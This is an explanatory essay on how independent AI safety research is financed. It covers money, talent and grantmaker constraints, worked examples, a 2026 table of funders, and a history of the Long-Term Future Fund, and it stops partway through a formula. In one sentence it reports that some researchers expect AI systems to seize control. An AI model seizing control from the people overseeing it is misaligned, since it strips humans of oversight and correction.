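# Funding or Building First: How AI Safety Research Is Financed and What Limits Its Progress

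## The question, the terms and who pays

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do a good deal of it. Independent safety work happens outside those companies, in charities, universities and small start-ups, and sometimes by individuals working alone. Philanthropists pay for much of this independent work, and governments, paying customers and the AI companies cover some of the rest.

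People in AI safety have disagreed for over a decade about what holds the field back. Some say it lacks money. They think a researcher with a good idea should write a proposal and look for a grant, because full-time research requires a salary and computing time, and money can usually buy whatever else is missing. Others say money does little without organisations that can hire, experienced people who can supervise beginners, software to run experiments with, and somebody who can tell a strong proposal from a weak one. They think researchers should build those things first and seek funding once they have something to show.

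Some of the disagreement arises because donors and researchers face different choices. A donor must decide where the next million dollars would do the most good, while a researcher must decide whether to spend the next three months applying for grants or building working software. The answers can differ, since a field's funders may have more money than they know how to spend while a newcomer with a decent project cannot find $20,000.

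Capacity-building, the usual name for the building side, means creating the tools, training, organisations and skills that let more safety research happen. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. It runs an open call under that name for projects such as mentorship programmes, coworking spaces, online infrastructure and career advice, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund keeps up to date. Some writers say "capability-building" instead, which is easy to confuse with work on AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Work that advances those capabilities may raise the risks that safety researchers are trying to lower. One donor can fund both safety and capabilities work. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports safety research, but Manifund describes its wider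 AI portfolio as leaning towards beneficial uses of AI and faster progress in capabilities.

### Five diagnoses

Before 2015 the field relied on small donations and the occasional wealthy backer, such as the investor Peter Thiel. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1 million. In 2017, as Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts, the couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit. At the time, OpenAI presented itself as a laboratory focused on safety.

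The belief that AI safety research is mainly short of money began more as a habit than as an argued position. Many early safety donors came out of effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good with limited resources, whose founding question was how to spend money well. It looked for places that needed funds and found them. There is now better evidence for the belief, at least for small grants. In 2026 a new scheme, grantmaking.ai, drew 581 applications and gave out $1 million. By Manifund's count, its reviewers endorsed 91 applications and 33 projects received money. An endorsement is a weaker commitment than a grant, but the round clearly had more plausible projects than it could fund.

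*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, was the main early argument against the habit of putting money first. It says a cause is short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. AI safety was one of its examples. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million to the Musk grants, which was what it thought the remaining high-quality proposals needed. It stopped there because it had run out of proposals it rated highly. 80,000 Hours also knew of other wealthy donors who wanted to pay safety researchers but did not think enough good ones existed.

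An economist will object that employers could end a shortage of workers by raising wages. The essay replied that higher salaries would not help much, because the relevant skills take many years to acquire and few people wanted to do the work. That seems right over a year or two but doubtful over ten. The evidence for a shortage was also mostly testimony from leaders about hires they would love to make. Anyone asked what an especially good recruit is worth will name a large sum, but that sum is little guide to the value of the next ordinary applicant. 80,000 Hours added a note in 2019 explaining that its general talk of talent gaps had caused confusion and that naming the particular skills a problem needs was far more useful.

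In March 2019 a writer using the name EA person posted *EA is vetting-constrained* on the effective altruism movement's forum. Vetting means judging whether a person or project deserves money, and a grantmaker does this for a philanthropic fund. Donors sympathetic to the movement had billions of dollars, capable people could not find jobs in it, and the writer guessed that ten or twenty budding organisations were ready to use the money to employ them. These organisations may have gone unfunded because grantmakers had assessed them and judged them too weak, or because grantmakers had too few staff to assess them properly and so gave to established names or to nobody. The post's evidence was anecdotal. One start-up approached at least four funders, and three of them deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays. The writer stayed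 anonymous to avoid endangering projects that the same funders might one day support.

Grantmakers replied in the comments, and several disagreed with the diagnosis. The manager of a fund for movement-building projects had received fewer applications than expected, had time to spare for vetting, and funded roughly a quarter of the applications. The fund lacked people starting projects, and a year later it still received only about a dozen applications per round. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought the post was roughly right but that "vetting" was too narrow a word. The easy grants had already been made, and each remaining one took more work because someone had to advise an inexperienced team, sharpen a vague plan or find a founder. Another commenter thought the shortage was in the time of a few senior experts whom every grantmaker ends up consulting. A fourth countered that venture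 capitalists rarely know a field as well as its leading specialists and still manage to pick companies.

Another diagnosis is that the field has too few organisations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement from August 2026, makes this case while introducing the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which for years gave small grants to individuals. The new fund wants to increase the field's "absorptive capacity", the amount it can spend well in a given period, and the announcement argues that this depends on organisations because they hire people and run projects. Courses and fellowships for training individuals are plentiful, but there is far less help for people starting new organisations. The number of founders also depends on how risky it is to try, since most would-be founders must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. A first grant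 of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project runs at all. This argument for building is also a request for money, published while the fund was fundraising. The reasoning still holds, because if early grants create the organisations that later absorb larger ones, then those early grants come before the building.

The remaining possibility is a shortage of ideas. A 2015 essay by 80,000 Hours reported that some funders held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on AI safety. More staff or grantmakers would not have changed those funders' minds, because they were waiting for a result. The essay also noted that earlier demonstrations of progress had brought large increases in funding, which is some of the best historical support for the build-first position.

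### A worked example

These diagnoses are easier to compare with numbers. Economists call an input a binding constraint if it is in such short supply that adding more of any other input leaves output unchanged. Imagine a field with enough money to pay 100 researchers for a year, enough experienced mentors to supervise 60, and enough grantmakers to vet 40. Suppose each researcher needs all three: a salary, a mentor and a grantmaker's approval. The number who actually start work is the smallest of the three figures:

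researchers at work = min(100, 60, 40) = 40

Suppose a donor doubles the salary budget. The field can now afford 200 researchers, but min(200, 60, 40) is still 40, so the extra money goes unspent. Training more mentors instead would not help, since min(100, 100, 40) is also 40.

In this example, which uses invented prices, each researcher costs $100,000. The field began with $10 million for salaries, spent $4 million on 40 researchers and left $6 million idle. Each grantmaker costs $200,000 a year and can vet eight researchers, so five grantmakers could vet only 40. If the field spends $600,000 of the idle money on three more grantmakers, it can vet 64 researchers, and the $9.4 million left from the original budget would pay 94. There are only enough mentors for 60, so 60 researchers start work instead of 40. A ninth grantmaker would add nothing, and the next dollar should go to finding or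 training mentors.

By the 80,000 Hours test, the field in the starting position is short of grantmakers but not of salary money. One extra grantmaker, at $200,000, brings in eight more researchers, while adding $200,000 to the salary budget brings in none. Money is still useful, because $600,000 brought in the other 20 researchers. Any claim about whether the field is short of money therefore needs to specify what the money is for.

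Real constraints are less strict than this. A funder that can vet only 40 people could still pay 60 and accept that some of the 20 it didn't vet will turn out badly. The limit of 40 is therefore partly a choice about standards, and participants in the 2019 discussion disagreed about that choice. EA person thought the standards were too high, while the Open Philanthropy grantmaker suspected that lowering them would be bad for the world but could not easily say why. A funder can also get around the limit by regranting, which means giving individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement. This spreads the vetting over more people but makes it less consistent.

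Grantmaking and mentoring also draw on the same people. Suppose 15 mentors supervise four researchers each, which gives the original 60 places. If the three new grantmakers are drawn from those mentors, supervision falls to 48 places, and the field gains 8 researchers instead of the expected 20. If senior experts' time is the scarcest input, as the commenter in 2019 believed, hiring grantmakers from the field helps less than it appears to. The trade-off gets worse as a larger share of experts take such jobs.

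Parts of a field can also face different limits at the same time. The forum's reference entry *Talent vs funding constraints* gives a hypothetical example of two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent twelve months looking for a suitable recruit without finding one. The other has under $1 million, barely covers its costs and turns away good applicants. Even if each reported its situation accurately in a survey, the average of their answers would not describe either organisation.

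The limits also change over time. In 2021 *Is effective altruism growing* judged that soaring asset prices and the new fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had shifted the balance back towards a surplus of money, larger than in 2015 both in absolute terms and relative to the number of people. FTX failed the following year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the writer Zvi Mowshowitz among its twelve grant evaluators. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in the fund's 2021 round. By 2024 he had plenty, and in 2025 many good organisations were outgrowing what the fund could give them. In both later rounds he was short of time to examine applicants, although he put in well over the required hours.

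In late 2026, the largest funder seems to face much the same constraint as the one in the invented example. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September, names staff time as the main thing keeping the funder from doing more.

### Who pays in 2026

The table covers the largest philanthropic funders and those most open to newcomers, plus one government-led programme. Most of the figures come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. "Est." marks an estimate by the bulletin's compilers; the other sums are the funders' own totals, plans or projections.

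| Funder | Sum for 2026 | Grant sizes | How applicants reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | $12,000 to $160 million | Mostly finds grantees itself; open calls for capacity-building and for founders |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million (est.) | Not published | No route for safety applicants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million (est.) | Not published | Mostly finds grantees itself; occasional calls |
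| Macroscopic | up to $100 million, all causes | $100,000 to $15 million | By email, though most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | about $100 million | $100,000 to $2 million for most grants in its autumn call | No unsolicited requests; occasional calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million, main round | About $550,000 on average | Open form for fast grants, which also enters applicants for the next round |
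| Lightcone Commons | $45 million, first round | Not published | Open form, rolling |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million (est.) | Not published | No form; a public proposal on Manifund may catch its eye |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million in total, not per year | £50,000 to £1 million | Calls for proposals |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million (est.) | Up to $20,000 for quick grants, up to $200,000 for career changes and new projects | Open forms; quick grants take five days on average |
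| Manifund | $8 million (est.) | Up to $500,000 | Public proposal on its website |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million (est.) | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Open form, rolling |

Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, and its autumn call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million jointly with Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit. Lightcone Commons is a new platform on which donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants, and it has decided its first round. BlueDot began as a training organisation. The Alignment Project belongs to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which received more than 800 applications for the first round and chose 60 grantees. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives the range of grant sizes.

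These sums are less certain than they look in a table. Coefficient Giving's figure is the most certain of the large ones. The organisation reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is much less certain. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had published no list of recipients. It also counts work on pandemics, cyber-defence and the effects of AI on young people as "AI resilience", alongside the safety of models. The estimate for Longview fell from $350 million in the mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* to $200 million in November. The compilers got the first figure by doubling half a year's growth in Longview's running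 total, and the second from a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

The table's twelve rows also represent fewer than twelve independent sources of money. Moskovitz funds the field through Coefficient Giving, and in 2026 he also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, to which the investor Jaan Tallinn contributed $34 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. An applicant who fails to convince a few donors and their advisers may therefore be unable to get money from half the sources in the table.

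The thirteen funders in the November bulletin expect to give around $1.85 billion in total in 2026, though this counts some money twice where one funder gives to another. The funders that the bulletin marks as taking general applications account for about $142 million of that, or 8 per cent. This share somewhat understates what a stranger can apply for, because it leaves out Coefficient Giving's open calls. Even so, most of the money goes to people whom a grantmaker has already found, so the field can seem short of funds to an unknown researcher even though it receives well over a billion dollars a year.

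## The argument that organisations must come before money

In August 2021 the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner was staying at the EA Hotel, which houses people working on causes that effective altruists favour. He had heard second-hand that donors had money for AI safety but could not find good ways to spend it. He tried to work out why in *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021). He wrote that he was no expert on funding or running organisations, and that he hoped people who knew more would reply in the comments.

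Steiner thought there were plenty of able people, but that they lacked training, places to work and funders who could recognise them. He traced the route from interested amateur to salaried professional to see where they got stuck, and listed six "opportunities" for anyone who wanted to remove the obstacles.

### From newcomer to paid researcher

A newcomer typically takes a degree in computer science, mathematics, philosophy or public policy, steers it towards AI safety where possible, and studies the rest alone. Steiner thought these degrees were often a poor fit for the work. The first opportunity he identified was to write course materials, perhaps whole textbooks, and encourage departments to teach the subject.

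Even with good materials, too few professors would be able to supervise, especially if the field wanted to start training people within six months. Steiner therefore proposed that research organisations expand their training posts, as a cross between an internship and graduate school. Trainees would spend two to five years producing work that was mainly their own, because a funder can learn very little about someone from a paper that lists them ninth of eighteen authors. The host organisation would lose some research while its experienced staff supervised, so Steiner wanted donors to compensate it by paying for the posts directly. He also worried that cautious admissions staff would fill the posts with people who already had ordinary academic credentials.

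The trained researcher then needs a job, but in 2021 only a few organisations did AI safety research, and each took on few people. Steiner thought most research goes better in a group than alone, because colleagues are a source of ideas, many projects need several kinds of skill, and an employer can supply hardware and administration. His third opportunity was to expand the existing organisations. Some people expected larger groups to run out of things to do, because they thought each group needed a leader with a single plan. Steiner thought this was true of engineering but not of exploratory research, and he pointed out that the established institutes already had people working on many different things.

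### The reputation loop

Existing organisations cannot grow forever, so the field also needs new ones, and these must persuade a funder to support them. A funder that paid everyone who asked would soon receive a great many pointless requests, so funders check credentials, read earlier work and consult outside experts. A new organisation has no earlier work, and the experts have never heard of it. It needs a record to get the grant that would let it hire people to build that record.

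Steiner's solution, the fourth opportunity he listed, was to entice people with "cred" to start organisations. He used "cred" as shorthand for credentials, previous work and standing with experts. Such people mostly come from existing organisations. A researcher joins a growing group, earns a reputation by doing good work and leaves to start another group, which in turn produces founders of its own. The number of organisations can therefore grow only as fast as people earn reputations and leave.

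Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has ten organisations, that each produces one new organisation every three years, and that none closes. After t years the field has

N(t) = 10 × 2^(t/3)

organisations, which gives 20 after three years, 40 after six and 80 after nine. As long as donors can pay for every group that reputable founders start, those founders are the binding constraint. Shortening the three years changes a great deal. If better training cut them to two, the field would have about 226 organisations after nine years. Delay is expensive for the same reason, because a field that begins to grow three years late has 40 organisations in year nine instead of 80.

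This is why Steiner wanted organisations to grow before anyone urgently needed them to. His fifth opportunity was to write a blog post urging them to try. He saw the same limit inside each organisation. Research groups and grantmakers cannot double their staff quickly, because each new recruit needs supervision from somebody trusted and experienced.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because people can also earn a reputation in universities or AI companies before founding an organisation. It also leaves out unknown founders, and backing even a few of them early can add many organisations later. Suppose funders back five in every three-year period, and their organisations produce offshoots at the same rate as the others. The field then grows from 10 organisations to 25, 55 and 115. By year nine, backing those 15 founders has added 35 organisations. If three of every five new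 organisations fail immediately, the six survivors still add 14.

Steiner suggested that a grantmaker with far more staff could talk to an applicant at length every day for a week, or spend four days on a proposal and return with suggestions. It could then check the spending weekly and have a trusted person ready to step in. This vetting would let through good applicants the funder didn't know, but established researchers could also use it to keep rivals out, and the funder would start to resemble a research institute. Lowering the standard for small grants might be cheaper. A funder can support many risky projects if they are unlikely to fail together, as an investor can with shares. Steiner did not know how well a quick check separates honest applicants from frauds, and he left that question to others.

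Steiner's sixth opportunity was for founders with no reputation, who he said should promise something that anyone can understand and check. The EA Hotel takes ten seconds to explain, and a few photographs prove that the building exists and has guests. Steiner admitted that he was describing what can get funded, which may differ from what should. He was fairly confident that spending on researchers did more good per dollar than expanding a facilities budget.

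### Nobody knows which questions to ask

John Wentworth, who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, objected to nearly every item on the list. He called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not settled what the problem is, which questions to ask or how to divide it up. He argued that a textbook writer would not know what to include, and the people running a training programme would not know which skills to teach. Organisations could not absorb many more people because they had not worked out how to split the problem into parts that people could work on in parallel. A reputable founder starting a new group would have the same difficulty. An unknown founder could open a hotel but could not promise a clear, checkable result on the core problem, since nobody knew how to state one.

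If Wentworth was right, the scarce input was skill at problems that nobody understands. He had described this skill in April 2021 in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*. A bridge takes many people and specialities to build, but enough resources will reliably produce one. For fusion power, the existing methods fall short, and more experts in those methods may not help. Wentworth believed that people could train for such problems as a class by learning widely applicable tools, such as probability, algorithms and optimisation, and repeatedly trying them on ten or twenty problems they don't know how to solve.

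One of Wentworth's examples is a card game in which the player must find a group of cards on which every colour of dot appears an even number of times. Written out as a grid of ones and zeros, the game becomes a standard exercise in linear algebra. Noticing this is the slow step, but typical courses mostly give students practice in solving the exercise. In 2021 Wentworth was writing exercises to teach people to notice, so he too wanted to build something before the field spent heavily, though he disagreed with Steiner about what to build.

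Steiner accepted much of the diagnosis but thought training could expand anyway. He had questions about OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 that he was too busy to test, and he estimated that they could keep about one intern occupied. He argued that a supervisor needs only some spare ideas and that a new organisation needs only people who are fruitful to talk to.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from Wentworth's premise that nobody knows the right approach, arguing that many people should explore many approaches at once and could start without a textbook or a senior supervisor. A standard curriculum might even do harm by giving everyone the same starting assumptions. The commenter suggested assigning each researcher a different literature to master, then running a tournament in which one player makes a proposal, another tries to break it and a judge picks the winner. Wentworth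 agreed that funding many small teams made sense on a small scale, but expected large sums to attract people who were good at impressing funders. The tournament has a similar weakness, since it makes proposals easy to produce but still relies on judges to recognise a good one.

### A buyer who cannot judge

Wentworth had already described that difficulty in a 2020 essay, *What Money Cannot Buy*. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English farmer used cowpox to protect his family against the disease. The king could have paid any price for the farmer's knowledge, but he had no way to tell the farmer from all the people selling worthless cures. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, from November 2020, applies the same reasoning to Jeff Bezos. He could probably cure cancer in five years by spending a billion dollars in the right way, but he cannot identify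 the person who knows what that way is.

The argument is weaker where buyers can test what they buy. The king's doctors could have tried each remedy on volunteers and counted who fell ill, without knowing why any of them worked. A funder can similarly check that a piece of software runs. Wentworth thinks alignment has no such test. In a discussion under his *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), he compared it with cancer research, where he thinks much of the money is wasted but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment researchers have no comparably good signal of whether they are making progress.

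A donor who hires an expert to choose faces the same problem in choosing the expert. In practice, most donors rely on people they or their friends already trust. Wentworth's argument explains why Steiner's loop exists. Funders ask for reputation because they cannot easily judge the work.

*Have You Tried Hiring People?* argues, to the contrary, that high enough pay would attract top talent. One objector replied that if a six-figure salary were enough, clever people with no interest in AI safety would already be turning up with original proofs and asking for jobs, and the objector had never heard of this happening. That is weak evidence, because people with no interest in the field are unlikely to know that a proof might get them a job, and many good programmers could earn six figures elsewhere. Higher pay would probably bring in more applicants, but the employer would still have to identify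 the good ones.

Wentworth has since become more pessimistic about training. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he reported that he had tried it to some extent and no longer thought anything could replace years of technical study. He recommended recruiting people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He based this on his view that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of important ones, and he expected most of them to disagree. If he is right, the missing skill takes longer to produce than his 2021 exercises suggested. But physicists with that training already exist, and a donor could pay them to change fields.

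### Where money would have helped at once

The most concrete objection to building first came from a commenter on Steiner's post who was at a university safety lab. Academic labs had no large clusters of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, so they could not train GPT-2 from scratch in a reasonable time, although OpenAI had released it two years earlier. They also had no research engineers, and some safety projects had waited more than a year for reliable people to carry them out. These labs already had an organisation, experienced researchers and questions to study, but they lacked equipment and staff that money could buy.

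This fits Steiner's advice to enlarge existing organisations, but it is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's view, because the labs had divided at least part of the problem into projects that an engineer could take on. He could reply that those projects did not address the core of the problem, and the comment does not describe them in enough detail to show whether that is true. The need for computing power has since attracted dedicated support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview*, the centre provides outside researchers with computing resources and funding.

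Another commenter wanted funders to give away more money and ask fewer questions. The commenter said they should check that a project was about safety rather than AI capabilities and that the applicant was not a scammer, then pay even if the idea looked dumb. The commenter expected some of the work to be great and people to forget the rest. A different commenter thought fraud was manageable because a grant that pays less than the applicant could earn elsewhere mostly attracts idealists.

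Whether light vetting is a good idea depends on how much money is going unspent. Suppose 100 people each ask for $50,000. A funder who vets carefully selects ten, and four of them do useful work, at a cost of $125,000 per useful project. A funder who vets lightly selects 40, and eight do useful work, at $250,000 per useful project. If the extra $1.5 million would otherwise have gone unspent, light vetting has doubled the amount of useful research. But if a careful funder elsewhere could have spent that money at $125,000 per useful project, it would have funded twelve more useful projects instead of four.

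The example also assumes that the 32 disappointing grants do no harm. One critic in the thread doubted this, because the field had no reliable way to identify mediocre work. The field relied on forum votes and on what well-known researchers would say in public, and applicants could try to win both. The advocate of light vetting answered that most bad grants would have neutral effects, and that there might not be enough time for damage to the field's reputation to matter.

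### Which premises have lasted

A shortage of organisations shows that building should come before funding only if somebody can build without a grant, and most of Steiner's own proposals need one. Training posts need donors, and the hotel pays its small team out of grants. In 2023 a commenter under Wentworth's post made the general point: "You need money first, before there is an org." Steiner's loop supports the narrower claim that donors with money to spare should pay for training and new institutions before trying to buy much more research.

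Even that was not happening reliably in 2021. A researcher replying to Steiner explained that everybody said they wanted courses and textbooks, but funders and employers chose people for their research. A month spent writing a course left less research to show at the next application. This researcher did some mentoring and organised informal meetings, but never kept up larger projects, including some that seemed most important for the field. Funding by the project made matters worse, because a one-year project might require a year of study first, and two years away could end a person's previous career.

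Steiner assumed that money was plentiful, but funding conditions have since changed more than once. In July 2023 Wentworth reported, mostly from conversations with grantmakers, that they now had more promising applicants than they could pay for. He concluded that grants for training and recruitment made much less sense while funders were turning away people who were ready to work. By late 2025 the prospect of new wealth had revived the older worry that people were scarcer than money. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* warns that many parts of the field are more short of good founders and researchers than of funds, but it also says that there were much better ways to donate at the time than the large-scale schemes it lists. Funders have since begun to advertise for founders.

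Funders still struggle to judge applicants they don't know. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) makes much the same complaint that someone in EA made in 2019. One commenter on the 2026 piece was puzzled that money could sit unspent for lack of staff, and claimed they could name five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. The piece and the commenter may both be right, since grantmakers don't need to do much vetting of groups they already know.

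Wentworth's claim that nobody could write a textbook has not held up, at least if taken literally, because the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) has produced one. But *AI Safety is Challenging*, a chapter of that textbook, calls the field "still pre-paradigmatic" and describes researchers who disagree about the core problems. Some expect AI systems to seize control, while others expect people to lose it gradually. A textbook can evidently teach students about these disagreements before anyone has resolved them, which is roughly what Steiner needed for his first opportunity.

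The loop also looks weaker for individuals than for organisations. Marius Hobbhahn had just founded an organisation himself, but his *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) concedes that joining an existing group is normally wiser. A researcher could also build a track record without an employer. The person who complained to Steiner about the lack of long-term support thought a first grant, covering a year or two of independent work, was quite easy to get.

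## Grants to individual researchers: the Long-Term Future Fund

For most of the past decade, people who wanted to try AI safety research without an employer usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. It opened in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each.

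Most grants fell between $5,000 and $200,000. A typical one paid someone's living costs for six months or a year of research, or while they retrained. Some were much smaller, such as the $1,500 Joshua Clymer received to rent processors for his first technical safety project (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). He tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They often didn't, even when they could probably have given the right answer. He published the result with a set of test problems for others to use.

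The fund's managers said they were filling a gap, because most large funders would not consider requests below a few hundred thousand dollars, and others opened only at set times or wanted a long track record. Asya Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, called it the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker. She became chair in 2021 and replaced the three fixed application rounds a year with year-round applications. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000. Training programmes later took over some of the work with beginners but also sent the fund new applicants. By late 2024, more than two-thirds of each cohort at MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, usually applied to the fund for a grant.

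### Who decided, and how long it took

The managers mostly had other jobs, often in AI safety, and worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. In 2023 EA Funds, which ran this fund and several others, had one full-time employee. One manager investigated each application, and the chair usually reviewed it too.

The fund's managers voted on contested cases. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small charity that maintains websites for newcomers to the field, asked for $99,330. The manager who investigated was strongly in favour. Two others studied the request closely and doubted that it was good enough, partly because the charity was spread across about 15 projects, but the grant passed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it expected most of its good to come from a few big successes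 and thought a grant that everyone mildly liked was less likely to be one of them.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Paid out | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 approved, 141 paid | $5.4 million | 19% |

The first two rows come from Bergal and the last from Zhang and colleagues. The average grant stayed between $35,000 and $38,000 throughout. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher acceptance rate of 37 per cent for January 2022 to April 2023, or 50 per cent excluding applications that the fund rejected at a glance. The managers published no payout report for the period after March 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the fund was in its last two years.

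Half the applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 had an answer within 29 days. The average over the fund's lifetime was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal accepted much of the blame for the delays. Rolling applications had given the part-time managers hundreds of separate deadlines, and managers kept leaving to focus on their main jobs. Each new manager needed more of her time than the one they replaced. She thought the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

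Money then ran short across the field, and in 2023 the fund put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants it would otherwise have made. It did not reliably tell the people affected. Commenting on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant described emailing twice in four months without a reply. *EA Funds grantmaking pause* later announced that administrators would process no new grants in June and July 2025 while EA Funds changed its legal home. Requests sent after 9 May had to wait until at least August. Such a delay was harder on the fund's typical applicant, who had no salary, than it would be on a salaried academic.

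### Living from grant to grant

Adam Shimi told Steiner in 2021 that time spent on mentoring and teaching materials left him with less research to show at his next application. He had never seen such work win someone funding over an applicant with better research. He compared the situation to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. The driver leaves him there because he can see that the man will have no reason to pay once he is safe. Shimi thought independent researchers were in the driver's position. The field promised to value people who taught, but by the time they applied for money, the teaching would be finished and a funder would do better to back someone else's research.

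Shimi also complained that nobody planned beyond a year or two. After a first grant, a researcher could look for a job at a large laboratory or apply again. He wondered whether anyone could renew a grant every year for ten years, and thought trying would be very stressful.

A few people received funding for several years. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and he and his colleagues used the time to develop a way of finding interpretable features inside language models. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, and the fund then approved $220,000 for a full year. But renewals generally had to meet a higher standard than first grants, since a fund that backs long shots wants to stop funding the ones that fail. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, a manager said the fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders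 but had no systematic way to help its grantees find further funding.

In early July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund held $992,870. It had been spending about $1 million a month that spring, so it had enough for about one month and could not easily have guaranteed anyone five years of funding.

Short grants also have an advantage when a funder knows little about its applicants. At $100,000 a year per person, $1 million can support two people for five years or try out 20 people for six months. If only a few of the 20 will be very good and nobody can tell which, the short grants are the better use of the money. This advantage disappears once the funder knows who the good ones are. The managers presumably learned much less from Smith's fourth application than from his first.

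The grant reports suggest what kind of work won funding. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who evaluated Turner, had not found Turner's research directions promising. He still rated the grants among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner did careful work and had partly changed Habryka's mind. He thought it more important to reward this than work he was already sure was valuable. He knew much less about Vanessa Kosoy's research, which is densely mathematical, and could find nobody to explain it simply, so he relied on references and on her contributions to other people's online discussions. These are sensible ways to judge someone in a few hours, but they favour researchers who write often where the managers read over someone who has spent the year supervising two beginners.

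The fund did pay for some teaching and outreach, so Shimi's complaint is too strong if it means that the fund never would. It gave Robert Miles $121,575 for a year of explanatory videos and related work, and Daniel Filan $23,544 for 12 episodes of a podcast in which researchers explain their ideas. In 2022 it gave MATS $316,000. All of these applicants presented the teaching or outreach as the project. Shimi was trying to do it alongside research, and a funder that judged him on research gave him little credit for the rest.

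### More money or more rejections

In the same 2021 discussion, Wentworth warned that large sums would attract people who were good at impressing funders. He based this on Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure and it stops tracking what it was meant to track.

A commenter replied that a shortage of money would be worse. The commenter argued that each rejection makes grant applicants who care about AI safety a little more cynical and a little more inclined to propose whatever funders seem to like, so funders could reduce this harm by supporting more people. If governments gave everybody an unconditional income, nobody would need to impress a grantmaker.

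The fund's own figures count against this reply, in which the commenter assumed a fixed group of applicants. In the year to March 2023, the fund spent seven times as much as in 2020 and funded nearly twice the share of applicants. Yet the number of applications that did not lead to a grant rose from 177 to 615, because many more people applied. Rolling deadlines and the collapse of another funder brought in some of the new applicants, so money was not the only cause. Still, a funder with an open application form cannot count on reducing rejections by spending more.

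Both sides agreed that dependence on funders distorts what people say and do, and the fund's managers seem to have worried about it too. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022. When the two organisations began to separate in 2023, *EA Funds organisational update* said one hoped-for benefit was that people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

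*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models the effort researchers put into impressing funders by treating a grant round as a contest. Each researcher has a project of value v, measured in scientific progress. The funder can't see v, only the strength x of each proposal, and it funds the strongest share p. Writing a proposal takes time away from research, which loses x²/v of progress. The loss is therefore greater for a stronger proposal, but smaller for a good idea than for a poor one written up equally well. Researchers recover a third of the loss because writing sharpens their thinking, and each chooses the proposal strength that leaves them best off.

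The simplest case has reviewers who rank proposals perfectly. In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, project values run from 0.25 to 1 and weak projects are the most common. The least valuable project to win funding is then worth

v* = 1 − 0.75√p

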